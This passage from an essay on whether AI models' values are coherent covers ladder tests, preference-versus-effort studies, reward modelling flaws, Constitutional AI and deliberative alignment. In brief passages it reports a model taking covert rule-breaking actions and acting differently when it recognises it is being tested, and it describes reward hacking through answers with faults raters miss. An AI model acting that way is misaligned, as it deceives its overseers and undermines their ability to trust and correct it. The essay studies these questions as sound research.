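| GPT-5.4 Mini | On | 74.3% | 70.0% | 44.3–70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Off | 41.3% | 77.2% | 18.5–41.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | On | 58.6% | 66.3% | 24.9–58.6% |

Reasoning made significant trends less common in all three model sizes, so flat or gently rising curves may explain part of the gain. Only the smallest model certainly improved by the stricter standard, which at most 25.3 per cent of its curves met without reasoning and at least 35.0 per cent met with it. The other two may have improved by as much as the headline figures indicate, or not at all.

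A second measure also suggests a modest gain from reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues tested how well the ladder step and the identity of the fixed statement together predicted choices they had held back. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, reasoning raised Nano's score from 0.854 to 0.943. But reasoning also raised the score from 0.615 to 0.679 when the steps were randomly shuffled, so most of the improvement did not come from the ladder. For Mini, the real steps had a slightly smaller advantage over shuffled ones with reasoning than without.

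A flat curve can be reasonable. If the fixed statement is about saving many lives, for example, a model may choose it over every grade of generator. But a model that answered "A" to everything would also pass every time, because it would choose each step in exactly ten of the 20 trials. Opus 4.6, made by Anthropic, had the highest pass rate, at 80.1 per cent with reasoning, but only 58.0 per cent of its curves had a significant trend. So at least 22 per cent of its curves passed without clearly rising. When it compared two steps directly, it chose the better one 98 per cent of the time, so it wasn't just answering "A".

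Failing the test doesn't always indicate a fault either, because a model can fail by chance. Suppose a model's true chance of choosing the ladder statement rose evenly from 20 per cent at the bottom to 80 per cent at the top. If its 20 answers at each step varied independently, chance alone would make most of its curves dip somewhere. Ajayi and colleagues used settings that make a model's answers vary little, so chance probably explains fewer of the failures than this example suggests, but their pass rate doesn't distinguish failures caused by noise from those caused by structural conflict.

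The clearest sign of conflict is the difference between the results of the two tasks. GPT-5.4 without reasoning picked the better of two steps 99 per cent of the time when it saw them together, but most of its curves fell at some point when it compared the same steps with other subjects. When people judge punishments, their rankings are similarly orderly within a category and less orderly across categories.

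The results also count against the claim that coherence grows with scale. Mini did better than the full-size GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning, and Llama-3.1-8B, a small, older model, passed 60 per cent of the time without reasoning. Reasoning raised the score of Opus 4.6 by 4 points and that of Nemotron by 2, but lowered that of GLM-4.5 from 79.5 to 70.7 per cent.

Any real improvement did not come from systematic reasoning as defined earlier. Each question concerned one pair, and the model could not see its other answers, so it couldn't look for conflicts among them. The GPT-5.4 models also reasoned only briefly, because Ajayi and colleagues capped their output at 150 or 200 tokens, roughly 100 to 150 words. Thinking about one case at a time seems to have made the smallest model's answers fit together better across cases, whereas brief deliberation had made students' ratings of jellybeans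 less consistent.

### Preferences that don't lead to effort

A value is a disposition that shows across many kinds of choice, so a ranking that appears only in answers to "A or B?" would hardly count as one. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether such rankings carry over to a model's work. They estimated how each of seven models ranked possible outcomes, and these rankings predicted 94 per cent of the choices held back for testing. They then asked the models to write essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. They told each model that if its piece won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, one that the model ranked either high or low. A panel of other models judged the pieces without knowing what the sponsor had promised.

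Across 8,400 pairs, the piece written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. The models produced no better work with the prospect of saving 1,000 lives than in a competition with no outcome attached. Letting them reason before writing the essays made no difference.

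The judges could recognise better work when they saw it. Pieces written under instructions that stressed the importance of doing well won 77 per cent of the time, with a reliable improvement in 25 of the 28 combinations. Telling a model that it was "world-class" at the task instead of "skilled" also helped. Promising a harmful outcome made the work worse, and those pieces won about 40 per cent of the time against pieces written with no outcome attached.

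Zhou and Ackerman conclude that these rankings don't motivate models the way similar preferences would motivate an animal or a person. This is probably right about effort, but effort isn't a perfect test of values. A conscientious translator who prefers opera to football translates just as well for a football club. Harmful outcomes did affect the models' work, which shows that consequences can matter to it. But the researchers chose harms that developers had probably trained models to avoid, so the models may have responded to a trained prohibition and not to their rankings.

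Other results suggest that rankings carry over to some choices. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, and the largest models named the option they ranked highest more than 60 per cent of the time. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched the donation advice they gave and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did tasks.

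### Learning from quick comparisons

A model gets its dispositions first from learning to predict text, and then from further training to give the answers its developers want. Without reasoning, GLM-4.5 passed the ladder test 10.1 per cent of the time after the first stage and 79.5 per cent after the further training. The gap overstates the effect of the further training, because Ajayi and colleagues scored the early version from its exact probabilities, where the smallest dip counts as a failure, and the later one from 20 answers, where ties are common.

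They also found that models with reasoning passed 89 per cent of the time on statements about life and species, but only 39 per cent of the time on those about personal freedom. They suggest that the models may be reproducing disagreements among the people who wrote the training texts. This is plausible, but the comparison includes only four ladders about life and species and three about freedom.

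In a common form of further training, people see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers fit a reward model to these choices, which gives each answer a score, and then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that raters pick answer i over answer j depends only on the difference between their scores:

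P(i,j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(i) − r(j)))

Suppose x is a short answer, y a friendly one and z a thorough one. Raters pick x over y two times in three, y over z two times in three, and z over x two times in three. This can happen even if every rater is consistent, since three equal groups with different rankings can produce this pattern, just as the donor's three moods did.

No scores can reproduce these choices. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) shows that an exact fit requires the logarithms of the odds to add up to zero around every circle. Here the odds are 2 to 1 on each pair, so the three logarithms, about 0.69 each, add up to about 2.08. The fitting procedure still returns the closest scores it can find. If each pair comes up equally often, those scores must predict the right total number of wins for each answer. Each answer wins two-thirds of its comparisons with one rival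 and one-third with the other, so it wins half overall. Only equal scores predict this, so all three answers get the same score.

The reward model then gives the same scores as if every rater had tossed a coin. Equal scores make sense in a game where each of three players tends to beat one of the others, and *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (2021) treats such players as equally skilled. But the raters in this example disagree about whether brevity, warmth or thoroughness matters most. Equal scores hide this disagreement without resolving it, and the language model doesn't learn when to be brief and when to be thorough.

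Xing's main concern is raters who don't look closely. He models the log-odds of a choice as

ℓ = η + βΔ

where Δ is the difference in value that a rater would see after careful thought, β is how much attention the comparison gets, and η is a bias, for instance towards a familiar format. An even split can mean that two answers are equally good, or that one has a serious fault few raters noticed. The choices alone can't show which.

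Uneven attention can also reverse a ranking. In an example based on Xing's, answer A is best, B is second and C is worst. Raters prefer A to each of the others 60 per cent of the time, because A's advantages are hard to see. They prefer B to C 88 per cent of the time, because C's faults are obvious next to B. The majority is right about every pair, but B wins 64 per cent of its comparisons overall and A wins 60 per cent, so the reward model gives B the higher score.

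Xing looked for circular patterns in 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. About 4.2 per cent of the variation in the votes was circular, compared with the 2.5 per cent expected by chance if a single ranking were correct. The excess is statistically significant but small, and it weakens if ties count as half a win for each side. The votes came from many people asking about many things, so the pattern may reflect their different needs more than inattention.

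One remedy is to record how long raters take. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. Their choices carried almost no information about how large the difference was (0.0001 bits each, where a fair coin toss carries one bit), while their response times carried 0.035 bits each. That is still very little, but it could add up over thousands of answers.

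Developers can also change whose preferences a model learns. Mazeika and colleagues drew profiles of citizens from United States census data, used a model to simulate what an assembly of those citizens would prefer, and retrained a model to match. They report that this reduced political bias, including in situations not used in the retraining. But the assembly represents citizens only as well as the model simulates them, and its members' combined preferences could also be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

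### Learning from written principles

Developers can instead write down what they want and use the text to train a model. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had a model criticise and rewrite its own answers using written principles, then trained it on the improved versions. In a second stage, a model used the principles to compare pairs of answers, and the researchers fitted a preference model to those comparisons. The principles replaced many human judgements, but this stage still turned comparisons into scores, which could hide circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

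Anthropic published a much longer constitution for its models in January 2026. Most of it explains the reasons for the behaviour the company wants. Anthropic writes that it generally favours cultivating good judgement over strict rules, but it keeps a few absolute prohibitions, such as a ban on helping to make biological weapons.

OpenAI's method, which Guan and colleagues describe in *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), relies more on reasoning when the model answers. The researchers gave a model the relevant safety policies, had it write out its reasoning, and kept the examples that followed the policies best. They then trained the model on those examples with the policies removed from the prompts, so that it learned to recall the policies and reason from them.

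Schoen and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, applied deliberative alignment to a set of principles against deception. In tests unlike those used in training, the rate at which OpenAI's o3 model took covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. Part of the reduction may be due to the model recognising that it was being tested, which the researchers found also made covert actions rarer. The study measured how well a model kept to certain principles, not how well its values fit together.

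In the ladder results, Opus 4.6 did nearly as well without reasoning as with it, while GPT-5.4 gained 17 points with reasoning. One might expect this if Anthropic trains judgement and OpenAI trains reasoning from policies. But the two models differ in many other ways, and flat curves make up a large part of Opus 4.6's score, so the results don't clearly favour either method.

### Rules, judgement or both

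The best argument for rules is that people can read them in advance and see when a system has broken one. A clear rule also makes irrelevant features, such as the order of the options, less likely to affect a decision, and is harder for a persistent user to argue the system out of. But a bad rule does more damage when followed by a system that talks to millions of people than when followed by one person. Jonathan Edwards reasoned consistently from his principles about punishment, and a model could apply a similar doctrine in every conversation.

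Cultivated judgement handles unforeseen cases better than rules do. Anthropic also argues that training a model on a narrow rule can teach it a broader, unintended lesson. A model trained always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this doesn't help the person, may learn to put protecting itself ahead of helping users. This is a reasonable worry, although it is hard to predict what a particular rule will teach.

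The argument against relying on judgement alone is that training passes on only as much coherence as the examples have, as practice does in Aristotle's account. Raters may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and they may overlook hidden faults. Their feedback is quick and clear, which Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for skilled intuition, but it can mislead. A model will get high scores if it learns to write answers whose faults nobody notices, much as the typhoid doctor grew more confident with each patient he infected.

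A mixture of strict rules and trained judgement seems better than either alone. Strict rules make most sense where one mistake could be disastrous, or where raters can't tell good answers from bad ones. Elsewhere, a system could rely on trained judgement while its developers use explicit reasoning to look for conflicts and revise the training. This is similar to how Hare wanted people to review their habits when they were calm.

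This kind of review is much easier with a model than with a person. A person asked the same question in two orders will remember her first answer, but developers can put both versions to a model separately, thousands of times. If the answers differ, the system could refer the case to a person instead of deciding, as Amina suspended judgement when her indignation embarrassed her. Even matching answers might be wrong, and this check would not have caught GPT-4o's ranking of nationalities if the model gave it consistently. Mazeika and colleagues had to work out the ranking and recognise that it was unacceptable.
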